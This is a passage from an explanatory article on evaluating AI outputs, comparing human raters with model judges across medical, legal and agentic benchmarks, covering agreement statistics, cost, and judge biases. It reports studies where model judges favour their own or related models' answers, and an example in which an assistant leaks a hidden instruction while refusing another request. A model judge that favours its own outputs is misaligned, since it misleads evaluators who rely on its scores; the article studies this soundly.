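Yes/no questions may also raise raw agreement without raising chance-corrected agreement. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained raters to answer questions about research papers and compared their answers on five papers with a consensus. Agreement was 81% on yes/no questions and 69% on multiple-choice questions with one answer. But people agree by chance more often when there are only two options, and the chance-corrected scores (kappas) were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.52. A sample passage later in the paper gives kappas of 0.54 for yes/no questions and 0.25 to 0.30 for multiple choice, which would favour yes/no. HealthBench uses yes/no criteria, and its physicians still dispute more than a fifth of the cases.

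Adjudication can make the final score more accurate, though it doesn't change how often raters disagree at first. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A vote won't correct the error if all three misread an ambiguous criterion in the same way. Two raters who disagree have no majority, so most of the disputed HealthBench cases would need a discussion or a third physician.

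### How many raters an output needs

In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied which way of dividing a fixed budget of ratings makes it easier to tell two models apart. With 1,000 ratings, an evaluator could have one rater judge each of 1,000 outputs, or ten raters judge each of 100.

The researchers simulated human ratings using patterns from real datasets, including comments rated for toxicity and chatbot conversations rated for safety. They also simulated two models, A and B. Model A's responses followed the same pattern as the human ratings, while model B's included random noise, so a good evaluation should find A better. They then looked for the smallest budget that gave a statistically significant result, and for the way of splitting that budget that gave the clearest result.

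The answer depended on the measure used to compare the models with the raters. "Accuracy" in the table below measures only whether a model matches the raters' most common answer. "Total variation" compares the whole spread of ratings, so it distinguishes a 6–4 split from a unanimous rating.

| Ratings | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
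| Safety of conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that evaluators often need more than ten to capture the range of opinion. They recommend more items rather than more raters when the goal is to match the majority vote.

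The advice to use more than ten raters per item should be applied with care. A budget of 1,000 ratings covers only eight comments at 120 ratings each. That may be enough to separate two simulated models when the noise affects every item, but eight answers can't show how a benefits chatbot handles the range of questions it will get. The advice also conflicts with the confidence intervals for total variation in *Forest vs Tree*, which were generally narrowest with one to ten ratings per item. The researchers did not check their results by collecting new ratings.

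The simulations also assumed that every rating was independent. In practice, one person scores many outputs, so a harsh rater lowers many scores at once. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by sampling the toxicity ratings in the batches that raters had scored. The smallest number of ratings sufficient for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

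If the evaluator only wants an average, such as a pass rate, one rating per output is usually the best use of the money. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that single ratings of a set of documents gave consistently more stable results than double ratings of half as many. A simple formula explains why:

variance of the average = (variance between outputs ÷ number of outputs) + (variance between raters on the same output ÷ number of ratings)

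With a fixed number of ratings, giving each output a second rating halves the number of outputs that can be rated. This doubles the first term and leaves the second term unchanged.

A record of individual scores has different needs. The rough HealthBench figures give a variance of about 0.07 between cases and 0.11 between physicians on the same case. With 1,000 ratings and independent errors, the trade-off looks like this:

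| Ratings per output | Outputs | Standard error of the pass rate | Reliability of each output's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.39 |
| 3 | 333 | 1.8 points | 0.66 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.1 points | 0.76 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.8 points | 0.86 |

Reliability here is the expected correlation between a panel's average score and the average score from another panel of the same size. Reaching 0.8 takes about seven physicians per output. An evaluator who reports only a pass rate can spread the ratings over many outputs, with only a few for each, but if others will use the individual scores as reference scores, each output needs several raters.

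### Expertise, fatigue and cost

Adding raters helps little if none of them knows the subject. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report that Google had told contractors rating its Gemini model not to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge. They were reportedly to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. That reply is reasonable for formatting scores, but it doesn't make a non-expert's score for medical accuracy more reliable.

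Experts can be the wrong raters too. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies, most with panels of five or fewer raters. In some of them, clinicians scored how understandable or empathetic an answer would be to patients. A clinician can check a dose but may not notice a term that a patient wouldn't know. Tallam makes a similar point about public services, where an official knows whether the chatbot has quoted a rule correctly and a citizen knows whether the instructions are possible to follow. An evaluator who separates the criteria can assign each one to people who can judge it.

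Raters are also inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician scored the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from fatigue, haste or chance. An evaluator can measure this by having raters score some outputs again later, without telling them that these are repeats.

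Heavy workloads make fatigue a reasonable worry. In the study by Mei and colleagues, each rater read between 50 and 138 papers and answered 37 questions about each one. The team had planned to cover more papers but cut the number because the task was so difficult. Tired raters may also be more tempted to rely on an AI model's suggestions.

Human scoring is expensive even without specialists. The final round of human rating in *How2Everything* cost $3,600 for 200 sets of instructions with three raters each, which is $18 per item or $6 per rating. Scoring 7,000 items with GPT-5 cost about $15 in total. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, human evaluation took 218 hours and was the largest cost.

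### What published studies report

Readers often can't tell how reliable the human scores in a study are. Mei and colleagues examined 284 papers that used people to evaluate long AI-written texts, all from major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 46% gave a figure for agreement between raters. About 30% gave a method for resolving disagreements. The most common was majority vote, followed by averaging and discussion.

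The 46% slightly overstates the problem, because some studies had a single rater and others settled scores by discussion, where an agreement figure may mean little. Among papers that reported more than one rater, 51% gave an agreement figure. But Mei and colleagues were lenient in other ways, crediting a paper for any information on a point, however thin, and the median paper still covered only 7 of the 20 details they looked for. Nearly a quarter of papers didn't give the number of raters. Among those that did, the median was three. No paper used a statistical power calculation to choose how many outputs to score.

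Reporting was not noticeably better in papers that used human scores to check a model judge. If such a paper reports that its judge agreed with people 80% of the time, readers may not be able to tell whether the people agreed with each other more often than that.

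## How closely model judges match expert raters

On criteria that a scorer can check in the text, the best model judges now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. They tend to do worse when a criterion depends on taste, local practice or evidence scattered through a long transcript. Most judges in these studies are models from 2025 or 2026, when models were improving quickly, so each result should include its date.

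### Checking one criterion at a time

Medical studies often report macro F1. An F1 score is calculated separately for passes and for fails:

F1 = 2 × (answers to which both scorers give that verdict) ÷ (answers to which the first gives it + answers to which the second gives it)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. In the earlier example of 100 answers, F1 is 154 ÷ 170 = 0.91 for passes and 14 ÷ 30 = 0.47 for fails, so macro F1 is 0.69. Like kappa, it falls sharply when scorers disagree about rare failures.

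On HealthBench, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians. The physicians' macro F1 with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. By a rough calculation, two physicians who each pass 77% of answers and disagree on 22.5% would have a macro F1 of about 0.68, so GPT-4.1 was close to physician level.

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 mostly reflects disagreement among the physicians, which limits how high any judge can score. This is only partly convincing, because although a judge has to contradict one physician when two disagree, a judge that matched them on every undisputed case would still score at least 0.80. So GPT-4.1 probably misjudged some undisputed cases too.

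*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, November 2026) tested much newer judges. It adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. For 77 of them, two physicians independently decided whether a commercial model's answer met each criterion, and a physician-led review settled their disagreements. Nine judge set-ups scored the same 997 items. The table shows the best set-up for each judge model, with the average error in an answer's total score (on a scale from 0 to 1).

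| Scorer | F1 | Error in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.851 | 0.144 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.847 | 0.197 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.824 | 0.226 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 0.261 |
| Physicians, compared with each other | 0.756 | 0.235 |

All nine judge set-ups had a higher F1 than the physicians' 0.756, but that figure measures the physicians' agreement with each other, not with the adjudicated labels. Against those labels, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any judge, though their own verdicts had helped determine the labels. A fair human figure lies between 0.756 and these scores, so the best judges are near physician level but haven't clearly passed it.

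GPT-6.1-Sol beat the physicians' figure on single criteria, but its total scores were further off. This can happen when a judge's errors mostly go in the same direction or fall on heavily weighted criteria. The ranking didn't follow model size or recency either. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, came first, though its lead over the next two models is well within the margin of error. It did better with its step-by-step "thinking" switched off. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, a GPT-5.1 judge with strict instructions averaged a macro F1 of 0.759 against two groups of physicians, while the benchmark's own judge averaged 0.826.

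Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, made a more closely matched comparison. They compared their automated grader with the majority vote of three physicians on 1,296 verdicts about a model's interpretations of laboratory reports. They compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician broke ties. The grader's macro F1 was 0.930 and the physicians' average was 0.904. The results varied by type of criterion:

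| What the criterion covers | Automated grader | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Identifying relevant findings | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Avoiding critical errors | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| Citing the right evidence | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Applying evidence to the patient | 0.848 | 0.801 |

Both columns are highest for calculations, which leave little to interpret, and lowest for applying evidence to a particular patient. Physicians also agree least on those patient-specific criteria, so the grader's low score there doesn't make it worse than a physician. Physicians did better than the grader only in judging critical errors, such as altering a patient's data or misusing a threshold. That gap is small and uncertain, but these may be the errors an evaluator most needs to catch.

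Results in law are weaker. For *LEXRUBRIC*, a benchmark of open-ended Chinese legal questions (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), three legal experts scored six models' answers to 50 questions. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with them on 79.4% of criteria, with an average kappa of 0.589. These two figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so the base-rate problem doesn't explain the lower kappa. The judge did better at ranking the models, putting 90% of pairs in the same order as the experts did.

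Some of the disagreement may come from experts rushing. Each expert received about $1.50 per question. If that covered all six answers, with an average of 19 criteria each, the experts earned just over a cent per verdict.

### Long reports and transcripts

A model judge can understand a criterion and still miss the passage that shows whether the output meets it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tests this with RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 items that each pair one output with one yes/no criterion. Some outputs are research reports averaging 7,100 tokens. The others are transcripts of AI agents working on code, which average 49,400 tokens and include every command, failed attempt and repair.

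Two groups of trained raters labelled all the items. They agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers rechecked the evidence to settle the rest. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a scorer's success rates on criteria the output meets and criteria it doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. All four judges are from the first half of 2026.

| Scorer | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
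|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |

Human raters and model judges were all less accurate on the transcripts, but most judges' accuracy fell further. Human accuracy fell by 4 points and Qwen's by almost 16. Length may be one reason, and another may be that a scorer has to follow the order of events in a transcript. Within the reports, accuracy also varied with the type of criterion. Excluding one model that did little better than guessing, the judges averaged about 94% on format and 88% on logic.

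The human figures are somewhat inflated because the raters' own labels were used to build the reference. RuVerBench is also easier than many real rubrics in one respect, because its researchers removed criteria that called for subjective preference or couldn't be settled from the available evidence.

The judges' two common mistakes were accepting partial evidence and adding requirements to the criterion. In one example of the first, a coding assistant refused a user's request to paste a secret key but revealed a hidden instruction while explaining why. The criterion was whether the assistant had kept its instructions hidden, and the judge passed it because it had refused to share the key. For the benefits chatbot, the first mistake would be to accept "apply soon" as a deadline, and the second would be to fail an answer that gave the right date but no time of day.

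How the evaluator runs the judge can matter as much as the choice of model. Tests on a fifth of the benchmark found that:

- putting four or five criteria in one request made every judge less accurate on coding transcripts, often by more than 10 points, but had little consistent effect on research reports;
- a stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on transcripts by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, by 9.2;
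- taking the majority of three to five runs improved accuracy, and further runs added little.

An agreement figure therefore applies to a particular model with a particular prompt. An evaluator who changes either needs to check the judge again.

### Judging whole pieces of work

Some tasks ask the scorer for a verdict on a whole document. The experts in GDPval compared finished work such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and often considered style and appearance as well as accuracy. OpenAI trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues score each comparison as 1 if the scorer prefers the model's work, 0 if the scorer prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie:

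agreement = 1 − (absolute difference between the two scores)

If an expert prefers the model's work and the grader calls a tie, for example, that counts as half a point of agreement. The grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, and the experts' average agreement with one another was 70.8%. These figures are comparable because both use individual experts as the reference. Guessing would score about 50%, so the grader's margin over guessing was roughly three-quarters of the experts' margin.

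The grader fell further short of the experts when judging outputs from OpenAI's strongest models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favour their own outputs. This is a problem because a company might use such a grader to compare its models with competitors'. The grader also couldn't reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks because, for example, it had no internet access or could run only Python.

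The experts worked from unlabelled files, but some could probably guess which model had produced each one, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Model judges can agree closely with expert raters on a whole document if the rubric divides quality into well-defined parts. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, had models score summaries of patient records with the PDSQI-9, a rubric already validated for human use. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human evaluators (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). Its median difference from their scores was zero, so it wasn't typically harsher or more lenient than they were, though individual scores could still be some way off.

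Reasoning models did best in that study, unlike in the Japanese one. Perhaps extra reasoning helps more when a judge has to weigh a whole summary than when it checks a single point. *LLM Judges Align with Clinicians on Clinical Summaries*, a HealthManagement.org article about the study, reports that teams of models added complexity without beating the best single judge.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, compared five ways of prompting a judge. They used four sets of expert-graded outputs, which covered argumentative essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to get harmful answers from models. The simplest method, which gives the judge one complete rubric and asks for a score, worked best. It cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline autograders. (On a scale from 1 to 5, being one point off is an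 error of 25%.)

With this method, GPT-4.1 did as well as, and sometimes better than, a small pilot group of non-expert human graders on the essays and one of the biology sets. This supports using a model judge in place of non-experts, as Dev and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't show that one can replace the experts whose scores served as the reference.

Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria made the RAND judges less accurate, whereas the RuVerBench judges did best with one criterion at a time. The two studies tested different things. RuVerBench used human-written criteria, each with its own human label. The RAND team generated smaller criteria from a rubric and then had to combine the verdicts into a score meant to match an expert's overall grade. An evaluator who already has separate criteria has little reason to merge them, but breaking up a holistic rubric may not help.

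### Local practice

The weakest results for model judges come from a study in Rwanda. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026) used 524 question-answer pairs. Community health workers asked the questions, and both people and AI models answered them. Six clinicians and five model judges scored the answers on 11 criteria.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1 from 2025, matched the clinicians on only 4 of the 11. Combining several judges into a "jury" added one more. GPT-5 was consistently too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient. The judges performed substantially worse on Kinyarwanda text than on English, and nearly all of them missed demographic bias that local clinicians noticed.

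The clinicians are an imperfect standard, since the study describes expert raters as highly inconsistent. That inconsistency may explain some of the mismatches, but it wouldn't explain why the judges did worse in Kinyarwanda.

Judges of the same generation did much better on South African hospital cases. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, averaged the scores of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Panels of two specialists had first agreed on their own diagnosis for each of 300 cases, then scored an AI model's diagnosis from 1 to 5. Other specialists re-scored 30 of these, which gives a human comparison:

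| Compared with the first panels | Model jury | Second human panels |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Rank correlation, clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Exact matches, across four scores | 20–32% | 30–37% |
| Dangerous diagnoses rated much safer | 4.2% | 16.7% |

The jury ranked the diagnoses more like the first panels did, but its scores were about 0.9 to 1.3 points lower on average, so with a fixed pass mark it would fail many diagnoses the specialists would pass. The large difference in dangerous diagnoses rests on very little human data. Only 30 cases were re-scored, and one or two mistakes by the second panels account for their 16.7%.

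The jury may have done better than the judges in Rwanda because it received the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer. It could compare two texts instead of relying on its own knowledge of local medicine. Missing context still caused errors. In one case, the specialists considered a diagnosis dangerous partly because the patient was young, but the jury wasn't given the patient's age.

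A rubric can also supply local knowledge, provided that it is correct. Hisada and colleagues compared their adapted rubric with a machine translation of the original. The translated rubric still required answers in a Brazilian conversation about chest pain to give Brazilian emergency numbers. The judge followed the rubric in both versions. It found that none of 54 Japanese answers met the translated criterion, but that 48 met the adapted one, which required Japan's 119 instead.

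For the benefits chatbot, the criterion "says that applications close on 30 June" is safer than "gives the correct deadline", provided the evaluator keeps the date current, because the judge can check the answer without having to supply the deadline itself. Advice that sounds reasonable but wouldn't work at the local benefits office is harder to write a criterion for, because the evaluator has to anticipate the problem first.

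The judges in Rwanda and GDPval were 2025 models, so newer ones may match experts more closely. The strong results from late 2026 don't settle this, because they come mostly from criteria that physicians had already specified.

### Cost, speed and coverage

A model judge can be useful without being better than an expert, because expert grading takes so long. In GDPval, each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each output. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model at over an hour each, or about a full-time working year. Few evaluators could repeat that for every new model.

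The reported savings are large but vary widely. In the Rwandan study, human scoring cost about 75 times as much as model judging. Dev and colleagues report that their non-expert graders cost over a thousand times as much as their best autograder. The clinical summary judge took 22 seconds per evaluation, while the human work on RuVerBench took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item.

These comparisons cover only the scoring. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 on experts to write the reference answers and rubrics for their legal benchmark. At the rate they paid for scoring, three experts could have scored all 18 models on all 649 questions for roughly $9,000. A model judge would save most of that $9,000 but none of the $154,000, and the evaluator would still have to pay for enough human scores to check the judge.

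Judges are also fairly repeatable. When Hisada and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B grade the same answers twice on unchanged criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed, while their physicians disagreed with each other on 24% of items. The comparison is imperfect because it sets one judge's consistency with itself against agreement between two people. But an evaluator can score every system with the same judge and keep a copy of an open-weight model to rerun the scoring later, whereas it's hard to keep the same panel of physicians available for years.

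Coverage is the advantage of model judges that human raters are least able to match. Hisada and colleagues' judge gave about 110,000 verdicts across 18 models and two versions of the rubric, while the physicians labelled fewer than 1,000 items. Coverage matters most for rare failures. Suppose the benefits chatbot gives a wrong deadline in 1 of every 500 answers. A random sample of 200 answers has only about a 33% chance of including one of these mistakes, while a judge that reads all 10,000 answers will encounter about 20. If the judge catches half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the good answers, a person can find those ten mistakes by checking about 110 flagged answers instead of all 10,000.

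## Model-judge errors that agreement figures hide

A model judge that scores all 10,000 of a chatbot's answers repeats any consistent mistake throughout. Agreement with human raters doesn't rule such mistakes out, because it is an average. A judge can match raters on most answers and still favour whichever answer comes first, or answers from its own developer's models. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges differ in what they reward, and that accuracy or correlation with people can obscure those differences.

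### Similar agreement, very different judges

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, where people had picked the answer they preferred, GPT-4o matched their choices 83.2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 matched them 84.8% of the time. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, in which one answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o was right 66.7% of the time (kappa 0.31) and Opus 95.6% (kappa 0.88). An evaluator using only MT-Bench would have seen almost no difference between the two. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

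Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 points on MT-Bench, and by an average of 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, a third set of paired answers. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but this can't explain all of it on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa there, had 84.9% agreement, which would give a kappa of 0.70 even if chance agreement were 50%. Its reported kappa is 0.51. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, since the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie and kappa seems to include them.

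Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness. Using both kinds also helps with human scores, since people can prefer a wrong answer.

### Position

In a pairwise comparison, some judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal this, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time.

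Two of the judges tested by Norman and colleagues came close to this pattern. Qwen 3 8B had the highest retest reliability in the study, 0.992, but when the answers swapped places it changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a retest reliability of 0.988 and changed 12.2% of its MT-Bench verdicts. The newest judges generally did better. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed 3.8% on MT-Bench and 2.2% on JudgeBench.

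A low average position bias can hide the problem too. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, where 0 means neither position has an advantage, yet it changed 18.1% of its MT-Bench verdicts. The changes apparently went in both directions and cancelled out. An evaluator should therefore report how many verdicts change as well as the average bias.

Older open-weight models were much worse. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Changing the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts overall and 78.8% for Gemma. Random indecision can't produce rates that high. If a judge picks a particular answer with probability p whatever the order, and its two verdicts are independent, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

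The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the winner changes. This cancels the advantage an answer gets from its position, but it also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. For Gemma, nearly four-fifths of the comparisons would become ties, so a better judge is the only real solution.

Human raters may be affected by order too, although none of these studies measured it. Randomising the order is an easy precaution for both human raters and model judges. A judge that scores one answer at a time against yes/no criteria doesn't have this problem.

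### Length

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is a little surprising, since longer answers often contain more. They caution that they used only one pairwise rubric.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a much stronger link between answer length and rating with newer judges. They had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 more points on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared answers to the same question judged by the same model, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer.

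A longer medical answer may well be more complete, and completeness was one of the five criteria, so this isn't necessarily bias. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long answers kept high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions, which no sensible rubric would reward.

An evaluator can test whether length affects scores by rewriting some answers to be longer or shorter without changing the facts. The same test works on human raters, whose scores can also depend on presentation. The raters in *How2Everything* sometimes missed obvious failures in text that read smoothly. Criteria that require specific content, such as a deadline, should also help, because extra length alone doesn't satisfy them.

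### Preference for a model's own answers

Ansari and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether judges favour their own answers. A judge that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one, so they compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Self-preference is how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. For example, it is 2 places if the judge ranks the answer second and the others rank it fourth. Self-preference averaged 1.22 places out of a possible 7 and was positive for all eight judges. The table shows four of them, and its last column compares the rubric scores (from 0 to 5) that each judge and the others gave to that judge's answers.

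| Judge | Self-preference, in places | Comparisons its own answer won | Score compared with other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |

Opus ranked its own answers above nearly all the others, but much of this was deserved, since the eight judges together ranked them first 69% of the time. Qwen's answers usually lost even when Qwen was the judge, though it ranked them higher than the other judges did. Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other judges did but gave them lower scores, perhaps because it is a strict scorer in general. An evaluator who looked only at Terra's scores would conclude that it was biased against itself.

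Neither hiding the models' names nor using a rubric reduced self-preference much. On the same 200 questions, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the rubric left it at 1.26. In simulated consultations with patients, self-preference was smaller, at about 0.6 places.

These figures show that judges rank their own answers differently than other judges do, but they don't show which rankings are right, because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. A model that identifies a certain drug as the right treatment will recommend it and then approve of an answer that recommends it. The difference in rankings could therefore reflect an error in medical knowledge as much as a preference for the model's own style.

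*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tried to separate self-preference from ordinary difficulty in judging, using models of similar ability as a baseline. On a set of mathematics problems, this baseline removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, self-preference remained statistically significant for 7 of 11 models. Self-preference seems to be real, but simple measures can greatly exaggerate it.

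Judges can also favour related models. Awuni and colleagues never let a judge score its own answers, but each family's judge supported answers from its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families gave misleading results. Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, because Qwen had written the best answers and Yi the worst. When they compared different judges' support for the same family, the difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi.

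Judges may favour answers from their own model family partly because the text is more familiar. Each token was about twice as predictable to a judge when the answer came from its own family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity causes it. Mukherjee and colleagues found no sign of the effect in the two models that both wrote and judged answers in their Indian-language study.

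Human raters have no close equivalent unless they score their own work, which an evaluator can easily prevent. For model judges, the best precaution is to use one unrelated to any system being compared. The same precaution applies to OpenAI's grader for GDPval, which did worst on OpenAI's strongest models. If the comparison covers every major developer, there may be no strong judge that is unrelated. The evaluator can then use several judges and leave out the related one for each answer, but this gives each system a different panel, so a strict judge will affect some systems more than others. Awuni and colleagues found that altering the make-up of a balanced panel changed 18.5% of pairwise results, so the evaluator should at least publish each judge's results separately.

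### Questions the judge can't answer

A judge may also approve a wrong answer because it can't answer the question correctly itself. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked six models' responses as correct or incorrect. The researchers then gave model judges pairs with one correct and one incorrect response.

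The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the experts. It separates the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong.

| GPT-4o's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without an expert's reference answer, GPT-4o judged answers well when it could answer the question itself, but poorly otherwise. Using its own wrong answer as the reference seems to have made its judgments worse. An expert's reference restored most of the agreement, and a small model with one could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

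Overall accuracy can hide a judge's poor grading on questions it cannot answer itself. Suppose a judge can answer 90 of 100 questions and grades 95% of those correctly, but only 60% of the other ten. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, although it is little better than a coin toss on the ten questions it cannot answer.

A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average kappa with the experts was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with one deliberately made wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15. References written by GPT-4o gave a kappa of 0.61, nearly as high as the experts' references, once people had confirmed that they were correct.

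The judges in this study date from 2024, and current models can answer many more questions, so the problem is smaller on existing tests. But evaluators tend to replace solved questions with harder ones, where a judge most needs a reference answer.

People who don't know a subject are in the same position. The experts in this study had the reference answers and could look things up, but still reached no clear verdict on 14% of the responses. Krumdick and colleagues excluded those responses.

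### Why a panel doesn't cure a shared error

Several judges can be better than one if their mistakes are independent. With k equally accurate judges, the error in their average score has two parts:

error variance of the average = shared variance + (individual variance ÷ k)

Adding judges reduces only the error that judges don't share. If half of each judge's error variance is shared, using five judges instead of one reduces the total variance by 40%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than half. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures the correlation between judges' errors, and the gain from using a jury, separately from accuracy.

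Mukherjee and colleagues looked for shared errors among 42 model judges scoring answers in Indian languages. Their clearest evidence comes from five judges and three human raters who scored the same 1,182 answers. The table gives average correlations between pairs of scorers.

| Criterion | Two raters | Two judges | A judge and a rater | Judge–rater as share of rater–rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
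| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |

Mukherjee and colleagues treat the first two criteria as subjective. Task quality is checkable because it covers whether the answer met the task's requirements. On the subjective criteria, model judges agreed with one another about as much as human raters did, but the judges agreed much less with the raters.

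If judges and raters all perceived the same quality and differed only through independent errors, the correlation between a judge and a rater on linguistic acceptability would be √(0.357 × 0.356), or about 0.36. The actual correlation was 0.207. Dividing this by 0.36 gives 0.58, a rough estimate of how closely the judges' shared view matches that of the raters once individual errors have averaged out. The same calculation gives 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality.

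Mukherjee and colleagues also tested panels, comparing the judges and a held-out rater with the average of the other two raters. They reported the results as angles, which convert to roughly these correlations:

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (estimated) | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
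| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

On the two subjective criteria, a panel of these judges, however large, would fall slightly short of a single rater. An evaluator who could afford only one rater might still reasonably choose five judges instead. But adding raters helps far more than adding judges. If raters' errors are independent, a very large panel of raters would reach about 0.73 on both criteria, compared with 0.40 and 0.43 for unlimited judges.

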